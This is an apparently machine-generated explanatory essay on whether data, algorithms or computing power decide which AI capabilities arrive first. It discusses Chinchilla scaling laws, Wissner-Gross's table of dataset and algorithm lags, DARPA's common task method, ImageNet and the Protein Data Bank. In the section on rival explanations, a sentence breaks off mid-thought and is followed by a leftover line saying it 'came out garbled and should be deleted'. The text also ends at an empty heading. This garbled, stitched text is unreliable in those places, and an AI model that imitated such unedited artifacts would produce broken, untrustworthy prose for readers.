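# How data availability and licensing shape which AI capabilities arrive first

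## How can data decide which AI capabilities come first?

Training data are the text, images, recordings and other material from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns. The programs that now transcribe speech, label photographs or write computer code learned to do so from very large numbers of examples rather than from rules written by people. These abilities arrived at different times, and all of them came years before AI systems could reliably handle ordinary objects, which most small children can do.

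One explanation is that people had already recorded an enormous amount of speech, pictures and code, but very little of what hands do. If that is right, whoever collects, licenses or withholds data influences what AI can do next. A capability here is a task that a system can do to a stated standard, such as transcribing speech with few errors. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, music or robot movement.

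### How a model learns from examples

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model an example, compares the model's output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats this with the next example. Kinds of training differ mainly in where the right answer comes from.

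In labelled data, each example comes with its answer, such as a photograph with the word "dog" or a recording with its transcript. Some labels are by-products of ordinary work. The European Union and news agencies translate text every day, and broadcasters caption speech. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that speech recognition and machine translation became the great successes of language technology because people were already producing labelled examples in this way. Both tasks are much harder than sorting documents by topic, but nobody routinely sorts documents in a way that leaves millions of worked examples, so researchers had to pay skilled people to label documents by hand.

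Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training for a modern language model, needs no labels because the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage that already contains the correct one. Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* describes this as a type of imitation learning, since it pushes the model towards reproducing patterns in what people have written. Developers can use any web page this way, which is why they could move from thousands of labelled examples to trillions of tokens.

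Developers can train a model on its own attempts if they have an automatic checker, a program that tests whether an answer is right, such as a set of tests for a piece of code. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this at the Chinese company DeepSeek, as described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They gave a pretrained model problems with known answers and rewarded correct final answers, whatever the reasoning, without writing out worked solutions for it to copy. The model's average score on the AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant's score.

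The method still needed a pretrained model, and therefore the web text used to train it, as well as hard questions, a reliable checker and a lot of computing power. The gains were also concentrated in tasks whose answers a checker could verify. On AlpacaEval, a test of replies to general requests, the checker-trained model scored 24.7, while DeepSeek's finished model scored 87.6 after further training on written examples and human preferences.

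### The data explanations and their rivals

The simplest way data can decide which capabilities come first is through the amount of relevant material people have already recorded, for whatever reason. Halevy and colleagues cite a program that removed an unwanted car or person from a photograph and filled the hole with pieces of other photographs. The results were poor when the program had thousands of photographs to draw on, but the same algorithm did quite well with millions.

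Curation is the separate work of selecting, cleaning, labelling and documenting raw material so that models can learn from it or researchers can test models on it. Mihai, in *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, reports a lecture in which the computer-vision researcher Alexei Efros retold the history of face detection. Three algorithms that performed about equally well appeared around the same time. Efros attributed the breakthrough to the pictures *without* faces that researchers had added to the training set for all three. The researchers had worked out what the training data lacked, while the face pictures stayed the same.

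The remaining data explanation is whether developers may legally copy the material. The rules differ between countries, and in the United States much depends on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. But the law can shape the order of capabilities only if developers obey or fear it, and Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* that many AI companies train on copyrighted work without the owners' permission.

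Computing power, algorithms, commercial demand and the ease of measuring success are rival explanations for which capabilities come first. In *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Gupta (2017) credited progress in computer vision since 2012 to deeper models and greater computing power as well as to labelled data. Gupta noted that leading image models had grown from 7 layers to 101 while the available datasets had not kept pace. Larger public datasets were therefore not the main reason image recognition improved in those years.

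Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* makes a much stronger claim for data. It ties four breakthroughs to four new sources: labelled images, web text, human ratings and automatic checkers. It argues that the algorithms were old or replaceable, and that another design would have come along to exploit the same data. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* goes further and suggests that cultivating good datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold. The argument is weak on timing, because web text had been accumulating for years before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. If the Freethink essay is right that transformers "unlocked" the web, then the text was necessary, but the algorithm determined when the breakthrough came. The same applies to the essay's hopes for video. It says about 500 hours are uploaded to YouTube every minute, but expects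 training on them to wait for more efficient models or bigger computers.

The effect of commercial demand is hard to separate from the effect of how much data exists. Translated text exists in bulk because people need translations, and the same need makes a translation program worth building. Either demand or data could therefore explain an early success in translation equally well.

Ease of measurement is, to my mind's nearest equivalent in the literature, what the AI researcher

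 — that sentence came out garbled and should be deleted; the paragraph begins here.

The AI researcher Wei makes the case for ease of measurement in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei adds that digital progress has outpaced physical progress because of fast iteration. The law fits competition mathematics well, but it is a poor fit for fluent prose. Language models learned to write essays by imitating text, even though, by Wei's account, checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

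Data, computing power and demand all grew together, so the dates when AI capabilities arrived can't alone show whether data decided the order. Comparisons that hold one of the three fixed are better evidence. Efros once reviewed a paper in which a neural network beat his simpler method at guessing where a photograph was taken. The network had learned from more photographs, so he asked for a comparison on equal data, and the network's advantage disappeared. He claimed this only for that task.

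### When is a capability data-bound?

A capability is data-bound if more or better data would improve it more than a larger model or more computing power would. For language models, researchers have put numbers to the idea. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

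N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Loss measures prediction error as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since writing is never wholly predictable. A/N^a is the added loss from using a finite model, and B/D^b is the added loss from training on finite text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

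Chinchilla, the model that the team built to test its findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its model term is about 0.08 and its data term about 0.16. If only a hundredth as much text existed, the data term would rise to about 0.59. An infinitely large model would then remove only the 0.08, while restoring the text would remove about 0.43. A developer in that position is data-bound, and buying more computers to train a larger model would be close to a waste of money. The reverse is true of a model with 70 million parameters trained on the full 1.4 trillion tokens, since its model term is about 0.87 and more text would hardly help.

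The constants themselves are now history. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that rounding had made the printed formula worse. Their constants (1.8172, 482.01, 2085.43, 0.3478 and 0.3658) change the figures and leave the reasoning alone:

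| Case | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 70 billion parameters, 14 billion tokens | 2.37 | 2.30 |
| Unlimited parameters, 14 billion tokens | 2.28 | 2.22 |

The rows with the least text per parameter are rough estimates, because they start from 0.2 tokens per parameter and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits badly below about 0.4. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) trace errors of several percent at such extremes to the formula's assumption that model size and data act independently. In their measurements, increasing both together helps more than the separate effects suggest. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) adds that the formula fits the data used to derive it well but predicts much larger training runs poorly.

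There is stronger evidence on how to balance text and model size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion to make the best use of a given computing budget. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) confirmed the resulting rule of about 20 tokens per parameter in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. Since the computing needed is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, a hundredfold larger budget calls for about ten times the text. So although computing power is a rival explanation to data, using more of it well also requires more data.

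Lower loss also does not mean that every capability improves. Chinchilla used about the same computing budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text, and it did better on most of a large set of exam subjects. On college mathematics, however, it scored 32% against Gopher's 37%. The gap may be noise, but there is no sign that more general text helped, and the formula counts tokens without accounting for their content.

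### Five properties of a field's data

Nobody can fit such a formula before a field has models to measure. Five properties are observable earlier.

- The size of the existing stock. The Brown Corpus, an early collection of English, held one million words; in 2006 Google released statistics from a trillion. Efros thinks that text has now run out, and that images, video and touch are practically unlimited.
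- Curation. Raw recordings without labels, documentation or an agreed test may be of little use, however many there are.
- Legal access. Permission and possession can come apart: Baack and colleagues cite an estimate that some 480,000 books published between 1929 and 1989 are out of copyright in the United States, but nobody has identified which ones. Many other books that anyone may copy exist only on paper.
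- Whether a program can check answers. Wei looks for agreement on what a good answer is, checks that take seconds and run in parallel, little noise, and a score that ranks better answers above worse ones.
- The cost of making new data. One project to turn a chemistry textbook into formal statements that a computer could reason with cost $10,000 a page, according to Halevy and colleagues.

### What "arrives first" can mean

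A capability can arrive as a laboratory result, a public product or something in wide use, and the order in which capabilities arrive may differ depending on which of these is counted. Chinchilla was a laboratory result in March 2022, but its documentation ruled out a public release, so a timeline based on products would omit it.

The explanations affect these dates differently. A shortage of data can prevent the laboratory result. Legal risk may delay only the product, because a company can train a model privately and still hesitate to sell it. Wide use depends on demand and running costs, and the supply of data affects running costs. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule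 prescribes, because small models are cheap to run. A field could therefore have enough data to demonstrate a capability but too little to build a product that is cheap to run.

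## Do breakthroughs follow new datasets more closely than new algorithms?

If a shortage of data holds a capability back, the breakthrough should come soon after the right dataset appears, however old the method is. In his Edge essay, Alexander Wissner-Gross checked this against six famous advances. For each one, he counted how many years earlier the key algorithm was published and how many years earlier the key dataset became available.

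| Advance | Key algorithm | Years earlier | Key dataset | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences | 10 | Newspaper articles and other texts read aloud | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout, a way of searching ahead through moves | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
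| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, which combines specialised models | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and similar sites | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet labels images, 2014 | Convolutional neural network, a design suited to images | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled pictures | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, a way of learning from rewards | 23 | Over fifty Atari games | 2 |
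| Mean | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |
| Median | | 18.5 | | 2.5 |

Wissner-Gross tentatively suggests that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often go unused until a good enough dataset appears. The part about algorithms is well supported, but the part about datasets is much weaker. In all six cases, the basic idea behind the algorithm had been in print for at least ten years, so publishing it was not enough to produce a breakthrough.

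### Problems with the six cases

All six cases are successes. Estimating how often a good dataset leads to a breakthrough would require starting from a list of datasets, including those that led to none, and the essay has no such list.

The lag between a dataset and a breakthrough can also be short because of the order in which teams work. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as the breakthrough. Teams often collect data last, after choosing a problem and a method, so the data will be new whether or not they were hard to get.

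The essay picks each "key" algorithm with hindsight, and it dates algorithms differently from datasets. In five of the six cases, it says the system used a *variant* of an older algorithm but uses the original's date, while it dates each dataset by the version the team used. DeepMind first published its variant of Q-learning in 2013, and using that date would cut the Atari algorithm lag from 23 years to 2, the same as the lag for the games. The games are also an unusual dataset, because a program plays them and they contain no recorded examples for it to copy.

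The comparison leaves out hardware. Each system ran on the computers of its day, so a hardware column would show lags at least as short as those in the dataset column. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in playing strength. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Deep Blue's designers had planned on about 200 points for each tenfold gain in speed. By that account, they were mainly waiting for faster chips, though the grandmaster games helped.

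The 88% figure probably overstates hardware's contribution. Chess algorithms improved over the same decades that computing power grew, and a calculation whose only input is computing power also counts the effects of anything that rose alongside it. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single desktop computer from 1994. Their figure is 49% for Go and 87% for protein folding, though the protein folding figure comes from only five systems.

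Other attempts to compare hardware with algorithms give them similar weight. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a survey by Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields, in which gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that better algorithms mattered about as much as more computing power for image labelling. It also finds that these algorithms mostly reduced the need for computing power rather than data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that old algorithms only needed ImageNet to succeed.

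The speech row has the wrong date. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear recordings of someone reading aloud. Microsoft did not claim to match people on telephone conversations until *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). In calls between strangers, its system got 5.8% of words wrong and its professional transcribers got 5.9% wrong, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025). IBM measured human transcribers again and disputed the claim. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concluded that no system had yet reached parity on those calls, and that parity on calls between friends and family was "a distant dream".

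Moving the speech breakthrough to 2016 and keeping the 1991 recordings would make the dataset lag 25 years and raise the average lag to 6.3 years. Choosing newer recordings would shorten the lag again. IBM's explanation for the harder calls, that nearly all the training recordings were of strangers, supports a role for data. But it concerns what the recordings contained, which release dates don't measure.

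### One more case, and the problem of dating an archive

Adding a single case can change the average substantially. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, made its breakthrough in 2020. It relied on attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, which Google had published three years earlier. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that had opened 49 years before the breakthrough.

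| | Mean algorithm lag | Median algorithm lag | Mean dataset lag | Median dataset lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six original cases | 18.2 | 18.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| With AlphaFold 2 | 16.0 | 17 | 9.3 | 3 |

The mean dataset lag more than triples, while the median barely moves. The median is the better summary here, and the dataset is still the newer ingredient in six of the seven cases, so the one exception does not refute the tendency Wissner-Gross describes. It does show that the figure of less than three years between dataset and breakthrough was never stable.

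The average lag also depends on how one dates an archive that keeps growing. The essay dates Watson's documents by their last update, one year before the quiz. Project Gutenberg, one of the sources, started in 1971. Dating Watson's data from then would give a lag of 40 years and raise the average of the original six cases to 9.2 years, almost the same as adding AlphaFold 2 does. Dating the Protein Data Bank by its last update before training would bring the seven-case average back under 3 years.

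Neither rule works well. The first uses the date of the last update, so it gives a short lag for any archive that people still add to, even if the data has been sufficient for years. Using the opening date makes the lag too long, because it counts years when the archive was nearly empty. A better starting point is the date when the archive became large and varied enough for the system to work. Finding that date would require retraining AlphaFold 2 on the archive as it stood in 1990, 2000 and so on. But the result would apply only to AlphaFold 2, since a better algorithm might have worked with an earlier year's archive.

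### Morris's version for language models

In the Freethink essay, Jack Morris makes a similar argument about more recent advances. Morris ties four breakthroughs to new sources of data: AlexNet's win in a 2012 image-recognition contest, transformer language models from 2017 onward, training on human ratings in 2022, and the reasoning models of 2024, which learned from automatic checkers. Morris traces the mathematics behind these breakthroughs to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and to reinforcement-learning methods from 1992.

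Only ImageNet, the first of the four sources, was recent by Wissner-Gross's test, at a few years old in 2012. Web text long predated the transformer, compilers have checked code since the 1950s, and there have always been people willing to rate text. Morris can correctly reply that nobody had used these sources at scale before, but that makes the theory very hard to test. If a source counts as new whenever a method first learns from it, every new method comes with a new source.

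Morris's best evidence is an experiment in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer, until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. Morris infers that a dataset sets an upper limit on what any model can learn from it, and suggests that without the transformer the field might have settled for LSTMs, older networks that read text one word at a time. Similar results from two well-tuned designs are weak support for so general a limit. The suggestion about LSTMs has since been tested more directly.

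### Splitting progress into data, algorithms and computing power

The test came out of an attempt to explain a large estimated gain in the efficiency of language models. Researchers often measure progress by how much less computing a newer method needs to reach the same result. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient in this sense between 2012 and 2023. But they judged that this gain mattered less than the growth in computing power.

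The word "algorithmic" is misleading in estimates of algorithmic progress, because they also count gains from better-chosen training text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares these estimates to the way economists calculate productivity growth, which is the growth that measured inputs cannot explain.

To measure the effect of individual improvements, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced modern parts of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the modern parts reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9.

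They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes on the same web text. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 computing budget gives a 352-fold gap. Adopting the Chinchilla balance between model size and amount of training text multiplies the gain by another 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the team divided the credit on a logarithmic scale, and 88% went to the transformer and the rebalancing.

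The total is unreliable. It extends results from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude, and changing the difference between the two networks' rates of improvement by a quarter moves it anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The critique *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* also lists many techniques from recent Chinese models that the study never tried. But the study did measure the widening gap, which counts against Morris's suggestion. With the data held fixed, a field that had settled for LSTMs would have needed more and more compute for the same result.

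We can't infer from this how much data contributed, because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments comparing datasets. An earlier version of the study accounted for a factor of 6,930 out of the 22,000, and a reader in the online discussion *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* pointed out that one could naively take the missing factor of 3 as the most that data had added. Fogelson replied that the team did not claim this. The study measured prediction error, which may not track performance on real tasks. One of the gains it counted as algorithmic also came partly from data, since the Chinchilla rebalancing meant training on more text.

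Beren Millidge (2025) argues the opposite in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge credits training data that much more closely resemble the tasks used to test models, and compares the result to a child drilled for one exam. Millidge acknowledges offering little detailed evidence, but proposes an experiment that combines old and new training recipes with old and new datasets to see where the gains come from.

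For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Patel and Han took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

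"Mostly data" is a fair summary of those two numbers, but the gains overlap. Changing both text and recipe improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7. Each one's share therefore depends on which is counted first. If the new text is counted first, it gives a 12-fold gain and the new recipe multiplies that by only about 1.25. If the recipe is counted first, it gives a 3.7-fold gain and the text multiplies that by about 4, so their contributions are nearly equal. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because separate effects of text and recipe explain 88% of the variation in test scores, but the combined figure suggests the gains are rather less independent than that.

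They also warn against dismissing work on models. Much of that work made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit that experiments on small models cannot measure. Small models may also gain more than large ones from carefully selected text, because they have less capacity to spare for low-quality text.

Patel and Han do not really contradict Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach's team kept the text fixed, so their results could not show the effect of better text. Patel and Han began in 2019 with a transformer, after the biggest algorithmic change, and their largest runs used about a thousandth of the computing to which Gundlach's team extended its results. Patel and Han also scored answers to questions, while Gundlach's team measured prediction error. It can be true both that the transformer helped a great deal and that, among the small transformers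 that came after it, better text helped at least as much as better recipes.

The remaining evidence is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with a recent program called nanochat, which matches it for $73. The essay divides the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data, and acknowledges that these are guesses. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, corrupted training text by controlled amounts and found that cleaner text could substitute for a larger model, although moderate corruption did little harm. Adding noise only crudely imitates choosing between good and bad web pages, though.

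In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho, who led the 22,000-fold estimate, now thinks better data might account for most of what it measured. One reason is that models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with a theory built on scale. Another is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the compute, though that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

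*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) makes the strongest case for computing power. It compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. The computing power used for the best model had grown almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry were worth a factor of 7.5.

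But the study calculates computing from model size and the amount of training text, so a developer who adds more text appears to have added computing power. It also counts good datasets as part of each company's "secret sauce". Because data contribute to both categories, the 80% to 90% figure doesn't measure how much they mattered. Away from the frontier, however, models from the same company differed about 41-fold in how efficiently they turned computing into exam scores. On hard mathematics problems they differed 186-fold, which Mertens and colleagues think may reflect developers who targeted mathematics.

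Which data is better also depends on the capability. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile, which includes research papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did worse than the much smaller 2019 collection of pages linked from Reddit. The tests were mostly general questions in ordinary English, and a coding test might well have reversed the result.

Most of the text collections in the comparison were selected from Common Crawl, a public scrape of the web. The largest measured gain from data since 2019 therefore came mainly from extracting and filtering pages that were already there. That counts against the claim that progress needs a new source each time, and it suggests that models were more likely held back by poor curation than by a lack of new sources.

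## Why did some fields have usable datasets long before others?

Much of the improvement in web text datasets since 2019 came from sorting pages that anyone could already copy. Some fields sorted their own material decades earlier, though often after a long delay. People had talked on the telephone for more than a century before anyone published a large collection of recorded calls for speech research. How long a field waited depended mainly on whether someone would pay for the sorting and whether researchers routinely shared data.

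### The common task method

Speech researchers began sharing data as part of an effort to win back their funding. In the late 1960s John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, led a report that was pessimistic about the future of machine translation and wrote a letter mocking speech recognition. The US government then cut most of its funding for both. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the recovery to DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager there, proposed making research teams compete for grants on a measured task. Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) credits Wayne with restarting the funding and says that no other kind of programme could have been funded in the US at the time.

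This became the common task method, a way of organising research in which all teams get the same data, the same task and the same score. A round goes roughly like this:

1. The sponsor chooses a task and a score, such as the share of words that a program transcribes correctly.
2. Every team receives the same training data, with the right answers included.
3. A neutral referee keeps a separate test set hidden. DARPA used NIST, the US standards agency.
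4. The referee scores each team's program on the hidden test and reports the results.
5. The teams meet and explain what they did, and then a new round begins, often with harder data.

The test set has to be hidden because a program can do well on familiar examples by memorising them. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) particularly values the meeting at the end because it let every team adopt the winner's approach. It also drew in researchers whom DARPA wasn't paying.

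The 1987 contest had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learned its statistics from recordings. According to Koch and Peterson, the statistical model won narrowly. It won decisively the next year, when five more teams competed. Linguists had derided the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but the two contests settled the question after years of argument had failed to, even though counting correct words was a crude way to judge the approach.

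Mark Liberman, a linguist who has written much of the method's history, says that error rates typically fall by a fixed percentage each year, mostly through small improvements, until they reach a limit set by the task and the quality of the data.

Most later benchmarks dropped the referee. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the remaining parts as a task, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a score and a public leaderboard. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that machine-learning researchers posted their test sets on the internet, whereas statisticians would have locked them away. Posting them made it very easy to enter, but it also let teams keep adjusting a program until its score on a known test went up.

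### Funders paid for recorded speech

Speech datasets had to be recorded, and DARPA paid for some of that work. In 1992 it gave the University of Pennsylvania a grant to start the Linguistic Data Consortium, on condition that the consortium later support itself. Members pay an annual fee and receive every dataset released that year. The early catalogue included TIMIT, in which 630 Americans each read ten sentences aloud (Linguistic Data Consortium, *Classic Corpora in LDC's Catalog*). Texas Instruments collected the more ambitious Switchboard dataset in 1990 and 1991 with DARPA's money. An automated operator connected 543 people for about 2,400 telephone conversations, some 260 hours of speech (Linguistic Data Consortium, *Switchboard-1 Release 2*, 1993).

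Shared datasets were not necessarily free. Switchboard cost $10,000 until January 2000, when the Linguistic Data Consortium's *SWITCHBOARD-1 Price Reduction* (2000) announced a price of $2,000. That was still far less than the cost of recording 2,400 calls. The consortium now offers more than 900 datasets in 107 language varieties.

Speech recognition would probably still have arrived without this tradition. IBM had worked on statistical methods since the 1970s and could collect some data of its own. But Liberman and a colleague warned in 1993 that even the largest companies could not easily afford enough recordings, and that university researchers risked "being frozen out of the process almost entirely". Fewer groups would have worked in the field, with no good way to compare their results, and it might have taken them longer to abandon hand-written rules.

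### ImageNet and its crowd of labellers

By the mid-2000s the web had plenty of photographs for computer vision research, but sorting them was difficult. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, thought researchers were putting too much effort into algorithms and too little into examples that showed how varied the world is. In 2006 Li came across WordNet, a database that arranges more than 155,000 English words by meaning, so that "dog" sits under "canine" and "canine" under "mammal". Li could use it as a ready-made list of things to find pictures of.

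Fei-Fei Li first planned to pay undergraduates $10 an hour to find pictures for ImageNet, but at their pace the job would have taken 90 years. Letting an algorithm choose the pictures would have limited the dataset to what algorithms could already recognise. The team eventually turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pennies. Two workers might be enough to confirm that a picture showed a cat, but a miniature husky could need ten, so the team modelled how reliable the workers' answers were. After two and a half years, the dataset had 3.2 million labelled pictures in 5,247 categories.

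Few people in the field wanted ImageNet. Li's applications for federal grants failed, and in 2009 a leading vision conference accepted the project only as a poster. Sceptics asked why anyone would collect thousands of kinds of object when programs could not recognise even one well. In 2010 the team started an annual contest in partnership with an established European one. The ImageNet contest had 1,000 categories, compared with 20 in the European one, and about 1.3 million training pictures. The full collection later grew to almost 15 million pictures, according to *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners* in Communications of the ACM.

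The winning accuracy in the ImageNet competition rose 25.5 percentage points, from 71.8% in 2010 to 97.3% in 2017. In 2012, the neural network AlexNet beat the runner-up by 10.8 points. So Liberman's pattern of many small improvements does not describe vision very well.

Without ImageNet, AlexNet would have lacked enough labelled examples to train its 60 million parameters, and a contest that its doubters took seriously. The photographs, and the graphics chips AlexNet ran on, would still have existed.

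The careful checking of labels may not have been essential. Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt later assembled a dataset of similar size from noisier web pictures, and the main network designs ranked in the same order on it as on ImageNet. A rougher dataset might therefore have been enough, if someone had made one large enough and persuaded the field to use it. Koch and Peterson note that an academic project could afford the work only because Mechanical Turk allowed the ImageNet team to pay less than the minimum wage.

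### Protein structures and the rule that authors must share

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and its function depends largely on the shape the chain folds into. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures. At first researchers could publish a structure without depositing its coordinates, and many did. Crystallographers campaigned in the 1980s to make deposit mandatory, and over the following decade leading journals made it a condition of publication.

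The rule requiring researchers to deposit protein structures unintentionally produced training data. Each deposit was a labelled example that paired an amino acid sequence with the protein's measured shape in a common format, and funders had already paid for the experiment.

The hidden test came from CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Its organisers ask experimenters for proteins whose structures the experimenters have worked out, or soon will, but have not released. Teams see only the sequences and submit predicted shapes, which independent assessors compare with the measured ones. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close to the right place. Because the proteins are new each time, teams cannot tune their programs to the answers, as they can with a test set posted online.

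In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4, close to the accuracy of experiments for many proteins. It learned from about 170,000 public protein structures and also used much larger databases of sequences whose structures nobody had measured. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) cites protein folding as a case where AI depended on trusted, high-quality data.

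The tradition of sharing data would have been harder to replace for protein structures than in the other two histories. Repeating the experiments would have cost about $17 billion, using the common estimate of roughly $100,000 a structure, and no AI company would have spent that on an unproven idea. The CASP contest was probably less essential than the archive to building AlphaFold 2, though it let biologists trust the result almost at once. Scores on the hardest proteins hardly improved in the decade before 2018, even though the archive roughly tripled in size, so the archive and the contest were not enough by themselves.

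### Hospital records and failed experiments

Hospitals hold far more patient records than crystallographers have structures, but developers can rarely pool the records. Staff write them to treat and bill patients, hospitals use different software and codes, and much of the useful detail is in free-text notes. A contest also needs answers that everyone accepts, and even a tidy record may not provide one because the doctor's diagnosis may be wrong.

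Privacy also made medical data harder to share than speech data. Speech funders could record volunteers who knew what the recordings were for, but data on heart attacks has to come from real patients. The National Academies describe two American systems for sharing sensitive data. dbGaP, a federal store of genetic and health data, requires a separate review for each request, even repeat requests from the same investigator. All of Us, a national research programme, lets approved researchers analyse data and train models inside its own computing system, but they cannot take the models out. These rules protect the people in the data, but they also prevent the usual kind of contest, in which teams train models on their own machines and share them.

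Some areas of medicine, such as pathology, are exceptions because a microscope slide is much easier to standardise than a patient's whole history. The National Academies also mention programs that identify infectious diseases from pathology images after training on curated clinical datasets.

Much of the data missing from chemistry is about failed reactions, because journals mostly publish reactions that worked. The failures stay in laboratory notebooks, often without the details another chemist would need to interpret them. A model trained on published reactions has few examples of what goes wrong. Crystallographers have a rule requiring them to deposit their data, but chemists have no general equivalent for failed reactions.

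The Open Catalyst Project, run by Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, avoided relying on lab notebooks by simulating how materials behave as catalysts. The project built a dataset from the simulations and held a contest in 2021, according to Communications of the ACM. The winner, from Microsoft, borrowed techniques from transformers instead of using the field's favoured kind of network. Chemistry could therefore adopt the common task method quickly once it had suitable data. But the contest scored models on their agreement with simulations, which are approximations, so a winning model may still be wrong about a real catalyst.

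### A few datasets dominate

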